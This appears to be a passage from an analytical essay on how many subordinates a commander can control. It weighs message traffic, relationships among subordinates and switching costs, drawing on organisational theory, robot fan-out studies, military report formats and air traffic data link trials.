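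A similar but simpler calculation shows how narrow spans can reduce delay. Suppose every manager has s subordinates and takes one unit of time to read each report. A hierarchy covering N sources of information has log N/log s levels, each of which takes s units, so the total delay is s × log N/log s. A span of three gives the shortest delay of any whole number. A span of five takes 14 per cent longer and a span of ten 59 per cent longer. If each level also adds a fixed delay, assumed here to equal the time needed to read five reports, the fastest span rises to six.

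These numbers are similar to Hamilton's, but they come from a different argument. A manager with ten subordinates still gets the answer, only later, and the organisation saves on managers, which may be a worthwhile trade in peacetime. The calculation also relies on the fact that a total is no longer than any of the numbers that went into it and loses nothing the boss needs. A battalion's summary of five company reports, however, is either longer than one of them or leaves something out.

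Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont dealt with reports more directly in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). In their model, people who handle the same kind of information repeatedly become faster at it, so there is a reason to divide up the work. But a colleague must then spend time absorbing what they send. When specialising saves more time than absorbing reports takes, the most efficient networks pass information towards one person at the top, often through a pyramid. This implies, much as the formula above does, that a manager who needs less time to absorb each report can have more subordinates. Unlike the formula, the model also explains why an organisation would accept the burden of reports at all.

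Neither model gives the right span for a particular headquarters, which could be four or fourteen. Finding it would require measuring how long the people there take to handle a report.

### When the commander does not read everything

The calculation assumes that the commander reads every report in full, which no experienced commander does. This is a serious objection, but if some reports go unread, something has to determine which ones, and several of the possibilities are bad.

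A commander who reads reports in the order they arrive and runs out of time will leave the newest unread, which are the most likely to describe the present situation. Precedence grades correct for this by putting urgent reports first, but each sender assigns a grade without knowing what the other subordinates face. If all of them are in trouble, they will all mark their reports urgent.

When subordinates report by voice, the loudness of a message and the noise around it can affect whether the commander hears it. In the experiments that Broadbent's book reviews, listeners were more likely to catch the louder of two messages, and more likely to answer a call on a quiet channel than one surrounded by other talk. A subordinate in heavy fighting, whose radio net is full of chatter, may therefore be the least likely to be heard. In another of these experiments, listeners missed more calls when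 they also had to follow a conversation and move counters representing aircraft around a board, which is similar to what a commander does at a map.

Commanders can also select reports themselves by skimming all of them and giving full attention only to those that matter. Skimming still takes time, about 13 seconds for a 100-word report at Carver's rate. If the commander skims every report in the base case and gives full attention to an assumed quarter of them, the average handling time falls from 0.92 minutes to 0.45 and the span rises from five to eleven. Even a commander who skimmed every report and acted on none could keep up with only 22 subordinates.

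Alternatively, a staff officer can skim the reports and pass on only a quarter of them, which raises the commander's span to 21. On these figures, the limit is therefore five only if nobody can safely set aside three out of every four reports.

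## The case that relations among subordinates or switching between them sets the limit

The two remaining explanations of the limit, relations among subordinates and switching between them, concern work that depends little on how long the reports are. A staff officer who passes on only one report in four saves the commander reading time, but the commander still has to work out what that report means for the other units. If a company finds a bridge down, the company behind it may need another route, and the artillery may have to cover a different crossing. The report takes half a minute to read, while rearranging the other units' tasks may take ten minutes.

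### Counting relationships

In 1933, Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimated their burden because they counted only the people under them. In his example, which Gulick and colleagues reprint, Tom supervises Dick and Harry and has a relationship with each. Each man also behaves differently when the other is present, which adds two relationships. Dick's opinion of Harry and Harry's opinion of Dick add two more, because Tom must allow for them if the two are to work together in his absence. Tom therefore has six relationships to keep in mind with only two subordinates.

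With n subordinates, Graicunas counted three kinds of relationship:

- n direct single relationships, one between the supervisor and each subordinate
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has an attitude to each of the others
- n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) direct group relationships, because the supervisor may deal with each subordinate in the company of any combination of the others

These add up to

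n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Graicunas wrote that adding a fifth subordinate to four increases complexity by 127 per cent and working capacity by 20 per cent, though the correct figure for capacity is 25 per cent. He concluded that a supervisor should have no more than five subordinates and most probably only four. A supervisor with twelve subordinates has 2,059 relationships involving each of them, and Graicunas wrote that this explained many notorious military disasters, though he named none.

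Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the volume with Gulick, later turned the argument into a rule. As Rogers quotes it, nobody can directly supervise more than five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks". Nickols (2011) reports in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* that Urwick had helped Graicunas formulate the 1933 paper, so the rule is not independent support for Graicunas.

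The condition about interlocking work greatly narrows the claim. Graicunas accepted that a supervisor could control more people if their work did not bring them into contact, as with factory workers on separate tasks or branches of a company in distant towns. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise exempts the lowest level of supervision in business, where people repeat the same operation and output figures show how each person is doing.

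Graicunas also used the exception to explain why a British divisional general in the First World War could have six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded infantry brigades, which he thought had no regular cross relationships. That may have been true of their administration, but neighbouring brigades in an attack have to avoid firing on each other or leaving a gap between them. Subordinates may therefore need to coordinate much more in combat than in garrison.

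### From possible relationships to a limit

Graicunas's formula counts every relationship that could exist, and most of them may never need the supervisor's attention. Rogers criticises it for ignoring how often relationships cause work and how serious that work is. Nearly all the growth in the total comes from group relationships, which make up more than 99 per cent of it for twelve subordinates. A commander with six subordinates could meet them in 57 different groups of two or more, but probably sees them either one at a time or all together. Without group relationships, the total is n², so a fifth subordinate raises it from 16 to 25, or by 56 per cent.

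The formula does not produce a limit on its own, either. To get one, Graicunas assumed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are the numbers that four subordinates generate. He therefore assumed his answer, and he gave no observations to support it. He also appealed to the "span of attention", citing the finding that most people can repeat only about six digits after hearing them. But two subordinates generate six relationships, so if that limit applied to relationships, nobody could supervise three people.

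A more defensible version would count only the pairs of subordinates whose work interlocks and estimate how much of the commander's time each pair takes. In the base case of the previous section, the commander has 20 minutes an hour for reports and each subordinate takes up 3.68 of them. Suppose that each interlocking pair takes another minute an hour to coordinate (an assumed figure):

| How the subordinates' work interlocks | Minutes an hour for 3 | For 4 | For 5 | Most subordinates |
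|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.0 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 5 |
| Only between neighbours in a line | 13.0 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4 |
| Between every pair | 14.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 3 |

On these figures, the same commander with the same reports can control five subordinates or only three, depending on how the subordinates affect one another. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of subordinates, much more slowly than Graicunas's formula but still faster than the number of reports.

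Evidence from business does not settle whether relations or reports matter more. Rogers describes how Sears, Roebuck put 13 regional vice-presidents directly under its president, each with full authority in his territory except over purchasing. Graicunas's formula gives 53,404 relationships for 13 subordinates. The arrangement fits Urwick's condition, because events in one distant territory seldom affect another, but it fits the communication explanation equally well. Sears wanted its executives to have more subordinates than they could supervise closely, so that the subordinates would decide more for themselves. Subordinates who do so presumably send fewer questions upwards.

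The spans that organisations use may also reflect their managers' preferences. Some Sears store managers had put a layer of supervisors beneath themselves, while others delegated widely. Sears once moved the first group into stores without that layer and the second group into stores with it, hoping that wide spans would result everywhere. Instead, the managers who liked narrow spans added the layer again, and the others removed it. The spans in those stores depended on who was in charge, so they are poor evidence of how many people a manager could have controlled.

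### Time away and time to return

Research on people who control several robots offers a way to examine the effects of switching between subordinates. Robots can stop and wait for instructions, and a computer can record how long they wait. In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a set of measures for this purpose in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagine a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. The user can ignore it until then. Its neglect time is how long it can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user must then attend to it before leaving it alone again.

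If NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time, each robot goes through a cycle lasting NT + IT and occupies the user for IT of it. The share of the user's time that one robot needs is therefore IT/(NT + IT). Dividing the whole of the user's time by that share gives the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich call the denominator "interaction effort" instead of interaction time, because an observer can't tell exactly when someone is thinking about a robot.

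For example, a machine with 12 minutes of neglect time and 3 minutes of interaction time has a fan-out of 12/3 + 1, or five. The operator spends three minutes on each of the other four machines and returns to the first just as its 12 minutes run out. If the operator needs an extra minute at each return to work out where the machine is, what it was doing and why it stopped, the interaction time rises to four minutes and the fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1, or four.

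This formula restates the commander's time budget from the previous section. If each return to a machine counts as one report, the interaction time is the time spent handling that report. An operator who has the whole hour available and handles a three-minute report from each machine every 15 minutes can control five machines by either formula. Fan-out is therefore a separate explanation of span only if something other than taking in messages fills most of the interaction time.

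Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that plan as commands. They think that, however capable the robots are, understanding the situation (which they call context acquisition) is probably the largest contributor to the upper bound on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. Someone who steers several robots through their front cameras can see what is ahead of each one, but after switching to another must remember or search again for what is beside and behind it. A mixed group makes this harder because the user must also recall what each kind of robot can do. The sailors in Broadbent's listening experiments needed only a second or two to switch from one ear to the other and back, but they did not have to reconstruct a situation each time.

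Choosing which robot to help also gets harder as the number of robots grows. An interface can present the robots in turn, as a security guard's screen cycles through cameras, but then the one in most trouble has to wait. It can instead direct the user to the robot that seems to need most help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that such an interface might keep sending the user back to a robot with a broken wheel when the sensible course is to abandon it. They also warn that the user may take longer to understand the situation after an automatic choice, because they don't know why the computer made it.

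### Machines that wait for their operator

The simple fan-out formula assumes a regular round, in which each machine needs help just as the operator becomes free. If neglect time and interaction time instead varied at random around averages of 12 and 3 minutes, following the exponential distribution used earlier for reports, each of five machines would wait an average of 3.7 minutes each time it needed help, even though the operator would be free a fifth of the time. On average 3.2 machines would be running, compared with four in the regular round.

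Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the formula to include such waits. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and has not noticed that it needs help. If WTQ is the total time lost in queues and WTSA the total lost through failures to notice, then

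fan-out = NT/(IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1.

In this formula, the minute the operator spends regaining awareness of a machine's situation in the example above counts as IT. Cummings and Mitchell include reorientation in the interaction because the operator has already turned to the machine. WTSA covers only the time before the operator realises that something is wrong.

The revised formula counts a machine's waiting time as the operator's time, even when the operator is busy helping another machine. For the example with random times, it gives a fan-out of 2.8, yet adding a sixth machine would still get more work done, raising the average number running from 3.2 to 3.5. The formula is better understood as a penalty for delay. Whether the penalty is reasonable depends on what happens to a machine while it waits. A ground robot stopped beside a tree loses a few minutes, but a drone flying towards air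 defences may be destroyed in that time.

To estimate these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer assistance. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Failures to notice a problem caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for the queue. In the busier session, these failures accounted for 72 per cent of all waiting, even when time spent on decisions was counted as waiting.

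When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the computer assistance. The 36 per cent fall was with the most automated system, which armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer showed upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help.

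The experiment is good evidence that attention can limit span when there are few messages to read, but weaker evidence about switching. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure reorientation separately, because records of cursor movements do not show when someone has understood a problem. They recorded a failure to notice whenever a drone needed help and the operator was not doing another task, so they may have counted some operators who were silently thinking as unaware. Everyone supervised four drones, so the results for larger and smaller numbers of drones come from the formula. The percentages are also rough, because there were only three people at each level of assistance.

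### How many machines people have controlled

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood avoided some of these problems by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active. Eight people, each with 18 robots, raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes for the chance of a cash prize. All the robots had the same controls but differed in ability. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, a better one bounced off and kept trying, and the best planned a route around the obstacles it could see. Over 64 runs, people kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots active, 2.94 of the better ones and 5.11 of the best. With fewer obstacles, the average for the best robots rose to 9.09.

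The same kind of person using the same interface could control more than three times as many robots if the robots ran for longer without help. Olsen and Wood estimated interaction effort by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out, and the result was about the same for all three types of robot. The fan-out formula predicts this if effort depends mainly on the interface. But this result does not show that switching was the limit, because robots that run for longer also need fewer instructions.

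Another of Olsen and Wood's races bears more directly on switching. They shrank the display so that the maze no longer fitted on it and users had to scroll to find their robots. The robots had the same abilities as before and sent no additional reports, yet interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, and the number of active robots of the best type fell from 5.11 to 3.97. A poorer view of the situation was enough to reduce the span, although some of the extra effort must have gone into scrolling.

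When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the robots that bounced off obstacles, slower robots needed help less often, so people could keep more of them active. Interaction effort also rose with the number of active robots, from 2.53 for an average of 1.62 robots to 3.51 for an average of 4.44. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to the additional monitoring and switching. For the simplest robots, however, interaction effort was highest at the speed where people could not keep even one active all the time.

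The largest numbers come from machines that need very little help. In an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, while the operators monitored their progress on a map and redirected them when the situation changed. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Performance also declined markedly once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If that threshold applied to the machines in the earlier example, which each take up a fifth of the operator's time, one person could control three of them instead of five.

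*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) compares nine sets of results on how many vehicles one person can control. The lowest figure is one, for an operator who had to navigate a drone and operate its sensors without assistance. With some automatic navigation and a computer that proposed actions for approval, people could control four or five vehicles. The number rose to between eight and twelve where automation did most or all of the navigation, and the highest figure was for missiles. The comparison is only approximate, because Cummings and colleagues had to judge the degree of automation afterwards and most of the studies relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable.

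An operator with a wide span may also have less control over each machine. Cummings and colleagues describe one study in which operators became used to approving a computer's usually correct proposals and attacked more objects that were not targets. They also cite the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq, whose operators had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions. The system shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that an experienced operator could supervise the health and status of up to 15 drones but could control the missions and equipment of no more than three. Display aids improved performance but did not generally raise the number.

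### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what they predict if a headquarters makes one change and keeps everything else the same. In this table, "wider" means that the commander could control more subordinates:

| Change | Net is the limit | Commander's time for reports is the limit | Relations are the limit | Switching is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second radio net | Wider | No change | No change | No change |
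| Shorter reports | Wider | Wider | Slightly wider | Slightly wider |
| Independent tasks, with the same reports | No change | No change | Wider | No change |
| Longer unattended running, with the same words in fewer reports | No change | Slightly wider | No change | Wider |
| A display that makes re-entry quicker | No change | No change | No change | Wider |

Shorter reports would help to some extent under any of the explanations, so the size of the improvement is more informative than its direction. In the base case, eliminating reading time would raise the span by 84 per cent, before rounding to whole people. If every pair of subordinates also took up a minute an hour, the increase would be only 28 per cent. It would also be about 28 per cent if pairs took up no time but the commander needed a minute to recall the situation before dealing with each report. An experiment that only shortened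 reports could therefore distinguish traffic from the other two explanations, but not relations from switching.

Giving subordinates independent tasks would separate the effect of relations among them from the effect of message traffic, but only if they kept sending as many reports. They would probably send fewer, because they would have less to ask about one another, so an experimenter would need to make up the number, for instance with routine reports of the same length. Testing the effect of switching by letting machines run unattended for longer presents a similar difficulty. A machine that can work alone for an hour instead of ten minutes usually sends fewer messages, and the commander also has to return to it less often. If the commander could then control more machines, either traffic or switching could explain the increase.

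A headquarters could test whether switching limits the commander by changing the order of reports but not their content. If the 20 reports an hour from five subordinates in the base case arrive in random order, about 16 will come from a different subordinate than the previous report. A staff officer could hold reports and deliver them in pairs from the same subordinate, reducing the switches to ten an hour. If each switch takes a minute (an assumed figure), the commander would gain six minutes an hour, whereas a commander limited only by reading and deciding would gain nothing. The first report of each pair would have to wait about 15 minutes for the second, so the test would be safer in an exercise than in battle.

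## Whether reports can be shortened without losing what the commander needs

If subordinates could shorten their reports a lot without omitting anything the commander needs, traffic would be a weak limit on span, because a headquarters could loosen it by teaching people to report more briefly. Armies and fire services use fixed formats to shorten each report, and they have rules about which events to report so that the commander receives fewer reports.

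### How fixed formats save words

American soldiers report enemy sightings under the headings size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment, whose initials spell SALUTE. Army Study Guide, a training site, explains what goes under each. Size is the number of people, vehicles or aircraft, and activity is what they are doing, such as digging in or moving in a particular direction. The observer gives the location as a grid reference, or as a distance and direction from a known point. An observer who can't identify the unit describes uniforms, vehicle markings or other distinctive features instead.

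The SALUTE entries in this table come from an example in RELAYTO's online copy of the *Ranger Handbook*, a US Army patrolling manual. The free text is invented to show how someone might report the same sighting without a format.

| Field | Free text | SALUTE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Size | We have just seen a group of enemy soldiers, and there are seven of them. | Seven enemy personnel |
| Activity | They are travelling towards the south-west. | Traveling SW |
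| Location | When we saw them they were at grid reference GA123456. | GA123456 |
| Unit | I can't tell which unit they belong to, but they are wearing olive drab uniforms with a red six-pointed star on the left shoulder. | OD uniforms with red six-point star on left shoulder |
| Time | This was at two o'clock in the morning on 21 January 2010. | 210200JAN10 |
| Equipment | As for weapons, they are carrying one machine gun and one rocket launcher between them. | Carry one machine gun and one rocket launcher |
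| Total words | 82 | 24 |

The format saves 71 per cent of the words because the observer and the recipient both know the questions in advance. The observer can write 210200JAN10 without explaining that it is the time of the sighting. The recipient can also infer from the red star that the observer did not know which unit it was, because observers describe uniforms only when they can't identify the unit.

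The saving is smaller over voice radio. GA123456 is one word in writing but eight when spoken, and the time is nine, so the shortened report comes to 39 words against 89 for the original. Stations must also identify themselves even in brief messages. Where call signs and procedure take up 52 per cent of transmission time, as in the tank and infantry recordings, cutting the rest of each message by 60 per cent would shorten the transmission by only 29 per cent.

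A situation report describes how a whole unit is doing over a period, and its format saves fewer words. The first five lines of Army Study Guide's *Unit Situation Report* give the date and time, the unit, the start and end of the period, and the map. The lines for enemy activity, non-hostile information and the activities of the unit's own forces come after these. Those headings are so broad that an officer may well write ordinary prose under them. Narrower formats can let officers leave more out, but more formats are then needed. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide* has separate reports for railways, roads, tunnels, surf and shelling.

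Fire crews inside a building report their conditions, actions and needs (CAN). Daley writes in *Fire Studies* that conditions include fire and smoke, the state of the structure, areas already searched and possible locations of victims. Actions are what the crew has done, and needs might be another hose line or a relief crew. In a sample report in 1st Responder News, an engine company arrives at a house with fire at a second-floor window. The company tells the dispatcher in about 25 words which side of the building is burning and that it is laying a hose and starting a search.

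CAN reports may also save the commander some thinking, because a crew that states its needs has already worked out what decision it wants. A shared list also makes gaps easier to notice. Fire Engineering's *Reporting Your LCAN*, which adds location to the list, recommends that commanders use it to ask for anything a crew has left out. Brief wording can still mislead, however. Daley points out that a hose line can be in place without operating, so a crew that reports only that its line is in place leaves the commander to guess whether the line is operating.

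### What shorter reports do for the span

In the base case used earlier, each subordinate sends four 100-word reports an hour and the commander has 20 minutes to handle them all. Changing only the number of words gives these results:

| Words per report | Handling time (minutes) | Most subordinates | Mean wait with five subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 5 | about 32 minutes |
| 40 | 0.67 | 7 | about 4 minutes |
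| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.5 minutes |

Cutting reports from 100 words to 40, roughly what SALUTE achieves, raises the span from five subordinates to seven. Even if reports took no time to read, the span could not exceed ten, because 40 decisions at half a minute each would fill the 20 minutes. Shorter reports help much more if the commander keeps the same five subordinates, because the average wait falls by seven-eighths.

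These gains also depend on the commander understanding a short report as easily as a long one. Leaving out 60 words saves 15 seconds of reading, but if the commander then needs an extra 15 seconds to work out what the sender meant, he can again control only five subordinates.

### Sending fewer reports

American commanders can limit the number of reports by listing their critical information requirements, the things they most need to know to make decisions. According to Kellett-Forsyth's US Army monograph *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, a 1993 draft manual divided the list into what the commander needed to know about the enemy, what the commander needed to know about friendly forces, and what the enemy must not learn about friendly forces. The draft also had a category for exceptional information, meaning unforeseen opportunities or emergencies, which people should send straight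 to the commander by any available means.

A list of critical information requirements makes exception reporting possible, in which subordinates report only when events depart from the plan or cross a set threshold. Randolph House, who commanded a brigade near the Iraqi border in the 1991 Gulf War, told Kellett-Forsyth that before going to sleep he called his operations centre and named the information for which its staff should wake him. Kellett-Forsyth found no references to critical information requirements in summaries from three-quarters of the National Training Center's exercises in 1992, though other commanders may have done the same as House without using the official term.

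Exception reporting appears to widen the span far more than concise wording does. If each subordinate sent one 100-word report an hour instead of four, the base-case span would rise to 21. A staff officer who held back three reports in four would have the same effect. But the remaining reports would mostly describe problems, which would probably need more thought. If the commander took two minutes to decide on each one (an assumed figure), the span would be only eight.

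Under the US Navy's practice of command by negation, a superior still receives reports but does not have to approve each action. A ship's captain announces an intended action "unless otherwise directed" and carries it out unless the superior objects. The practice developed in the 1980s, when new sensors and satellite data threatened to overwhelm the officer in command of a group of ships.

If the commander in the base case reads every 100-word announcement, sees at once that nine in ten need no reply, and spends half a minute on the tenth, the span rises to ten. With 40-word announcements, it rises to 22. Shorter wording helps much more here than before because reading now takes up most of the handling time.

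The length of an announcement may also determine whether the commander can object in time. If ten subordinates sent 100-word announcements, each would wait an average of 22 minutes to be read, and the captain might already have acted. With 40-word announcements, the wait would be about half a minute. Even then, a captain may do something that makes sense for the ship but escalates the wider situation. The steady flow of information may also tempt the commander to interfere, which would use up the time the announcements were meant to save.

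### How commanders use what they receive

All these methods assume that people can work out beforehand what a commander needs to know. In the mid-1980s, the US Army tried to draw up a standard list of this information so that its computers could supply it. Researchers surveyed division and corps commanders, a group of generals discussed the results, and the study concluded that a division commander's decisions depended on a finite set of items. A second study extended the list to corps, brigades and battalions.

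The same Army agency then sponsored a study by RAND, a research institute, which rejected that approach. *Understanding Commanders' Information Needs* (Kahan, Worley and Stasz, 2000), a new edition of a 1989 report, drew on observations of army group, corps and division command posts in 12 exercises and on interviews with former commanders, writers of doctrine and other experts. The researchers tried to find out why people in the command posts passed on information and what its recipients did with it.

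According to work quoted in *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007), a commander interprets information through a mental image of the battlefield, including its history and what may happen next. The value of a fact depends on how it fits that image, so nobody can rank facts in advance for every commander. The same work estimates that the image probably has about five to nine major components.

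Kahan and colleagues described three modes in which information reaches the commander. In the pipeline mode, people send standard information in a set order and format, as in a routine report or a formal briefing. In the alarm mode, they report when a particular event occurs. The commander may have named the event, or subordinates who understand the commander's image may recognise that it matters. In the tree mode, the commander asks questions, and each answer may lead to another question. A commander who notices something odd in a routine report, for example, might keep asking until the image makes sense again.

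Fixed formats suit routine reports, and exception reporting suits warnings of unexpected events. Neither helps much when a commander is trying to understand a surprise, because the commander does not yet know what to ask. Concise reports may also depend on long conversations beforehand. Kahan and colleagues recommended that the Army regularly use back-briefing, in which subordinates explain a plan back to the superior who gave it, and train staffs to share their commander's mental picture of the situation.

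The study is also evidence against the communication explanation itself. Spinuzzi reports that Kahan and colleagues did not accept the popular view that information overload was a significant problem in Army command posts. They regarded overload as a symptom of badly designed systems that made it hard for people to get the information they wanted. This finding deserves weight because the researchers watched headquarters at work. But they were watching exercises, and headquarters at division level and above have large staffs, who may have absorbed most of the messages before they reached the general, whereas a company commander under fire has much less help.

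A commander can also receive too many messages and still have too little useful information. House told Kellett-Forsyth that he was inundated, mostly with information suited to the decisions of a four-star general several levels above him. All four Gulf War commanders she interviewed said they did not have enough information to make decisions. Shortening the reports would have helped House little, because he did not need most of them.

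### What short reports leave out

Exception reporting makes silence ambiguous, because a silent subordinate may be fine or unable to report. The commander is most likely to miss trouble when the trouble itself prevents the report. Suppose a subordinate has a 10 per cent chance of serious trouble in any hour and will report it if the radio works. If the radio fails 5 per cent of the time regardless of events, a silent subordinate has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being in trouble. If trouble instead knocks out the radio half the time, that chance rises to 5.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of five silent subordinates is in trouble is then 24 per cent.

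House took precautions against this. His scouts and radar team watched a road from a knoll and would be the first to see a large Iraqi force approaching. Every night he parked his tank nearby and told them to come and wake him if their equipment failed or they lost communications. The arrangement worked without a radio only because he was close enough to reach on foot.

Regular reports are a more general remedy. Fire Engineering's *Firefighter Training Drill* calls for a progress report every ten minutes, and also when crews need more resources or can release some. A missed report then warns the commander fairly soon. But five crews reporting every ten minutes would send 30 routine reports an hour, 50% more than the 20 reports of all kinds in the base case.

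Formats can also hide changes. One US Army division's report formats use colours to show how much of something a unit has on hand: green for 80 per cent or more, amber for 60 to 79, red for 40 to 59 and black for anything less. A unit that drops from 79 to 60 per cent reports amber both times, although it has lost almost a quarter of what it had.

A list of what the commander needs to know also cannot include questions that nobody thought to ask. Spinuzzi describes how Colonel Gregory Fontenot took a brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to help carry out the peace agreement. Fontenot began with questions about the enemy tied to decisions he expected to make, as he would have in a conventional war. Within weeks he found most of them irrelevant and began asking about population, economics, culture and his brigade's effectiveness. *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander's Critical Information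 Requirements* (2020) recommends reviewing the list periodically as the mission changes, but a review can only add questions that someone has already recognised as important.

Even a report with the right fields may omit the reasons for believing it. *Organizations* (1958), by James March and Herbert Simon, uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from evidence and passing on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can then do little to check the inferences and must trust the sender. Reports become shorter as they go up the hierarchy partly because people at each level do this, and a commander at the top may mistake a guess made several levels below for a fact.

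House told Kellett-Forsyth that he had very detailed map overlays of the Iraqi defences, produced from national intelligence sources. They showed a five-mile fire trench, a ditch that defenders fill with oil and set alight, directly in front of his brigade. House was suspicious because the overlays showed none of the positions that would normally support such a trench. A drone flew over every night to photograph it, but day after day he failed to get the information. He eventually launched a reconnaissance in force, with bridging equipment for crossing the trench, and discovered that it was a newly asphalted road.

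Somebody had presumably decided that a dark line in an image was a trench, and House received that conclusion without the image. His account is a recollection, and it does not show whether the image was unclear or the analyst careless. House lacked the evidence behind the conclusion, and a report's word count does not measure how much evidence it includes. A longer written report might have contained the same mistake, but a single photograph might have allowed him to correct it.

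Observers can reduce this problem by reporting what they saw. When teaching SALUTE, the Army tells them to report three enemy tanks rather than a tank platoon. Giving the number takes no extra words, and the recipient can still consider whether the tanks belong to a larger unit.

Longer reports and briefings lose information too, so it would be unfair to expect short ones to lose none. *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups, June 1980* (1980) used a questionnaire to measure how much 13 battalion command groups had passed on and remembered from a brigade briefing. People communicated between 17 and 80 per cent of the required information that was available, depending on the channel. A format that reliably delivers six important facts may therefore be better than a long briefing that people only partly remember.

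### Looking past the reports

To make up for what shortened reports leave out, van Creveld proposes a "directed telescope" in *Command in War*, a way for commanders to look past the regular reports at whatever they choose. Napoleon, for instance, sent trusted officers to examine particular units or stretches of ground and report to him personally. Van Creveld thought that regular reports should ideally help the commander see what to ask, and that the commander should use the telescope to get the answers. He also warned that subordinates might resent it.

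Spinuzzi makes a related argument for letting commanders see some raw information. He relies largely on the psychologist Gary Klein, who holds that experienced people make good decisions by recognising patterns and noticing anomalies, which they can't do if someone has already removed the details. House's doubts about the trench fit this view, since he noticed that something was missing from a detailed picture. A one-line report of an obstacle would have given him less reason to be suspicious.

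House also sent other people to observe for him. When his brigade was about to move 300 kilometres and he could not reach the officer in charge of the fuel tankers, he sent his executive officer to find them and stay with them. The brigade had enough fuel for the move and refuelled several other units. This took little of House's own time, but he had to do without his executive officer, a lieutenant colonel, in the meantime.

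Much of the time, however, he went to see for himself, because the reports in his operations centre were normally 24 hours old. He covered about 17,000 miles in his vehicles during the deployment. That averages 103 miles a day over the 165 days from the start of the brigade's deployment to the ceasefire, or about four hours' driving a day at an assumed 25 miles an hour. He could presumably listen to the radio on the way, but he could not study a map or read a report as easily as at a desk.

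As a rough estimate from the base case, if five subordinates cut their reports from 100 words to 40, the commander saves about five minutes an hour. With the minute and a half that was already spare, that is enough time to control two more subordinates. But if the commander spends five of the 20 minutes checking things at first hand, the limit remains five subordinates.

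## Whether relieving the channel lets one person control more

More communication capacity should widen a commander's span of control only if a crowded channel is what limits it. Communication has at times become cheaper or less crowded for air traffic controllers, army officers and factory managers, but most researchers who studied those changes measured something other than span.

### Fewer words on the controller's frequency

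An en route air traffic controller handles a block of airspace, called a sector, and talks to every aircraft in it on one radio frequency. Pilots don't work for the controller, but each takes instructions from one controller at a time and reports back, so the number of aircraft in a sector is a fair equivalent of span. According to Nextgov's *FAA plan will reduce voice congestion in the airwaves* (1999), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) argued that radio congestion limited how many aircraft a controller could talk to, and therefore how many controllers could allow into a sector. This is the same argument as the one from Hammett's division net.

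The FAA planned to replace much routine speech with data link, which carries text messages between the controller's computer and the cockpit. In 1995 and 1996 it tested data link in simulations of two of its most congested facilities, in the Newark and Atlanta areas. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Data Link and Stuck Microphones* (2000) calls the results promising but mixed, and reports significantly less voice traffic and shorter delays.

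Shingledecker, Giles and colleagues, in *Projecting the Effect of CPDLC on NAS Capacity*, pooled nine measurements from simulations that American and European researchers ran between 1990 and 2002. Real controllers handled simulated traffic, and the share of aircraft with data link varied:

| Aircraft with data link | Fall in voice radio use (simulated) | Fall in workload (calculated) | Extra aircraft per sector (projected) |
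|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 35–45% | 12–16% | 6–8% |
| 75% | 61% | 21% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 84% | 29% | 14.5% |

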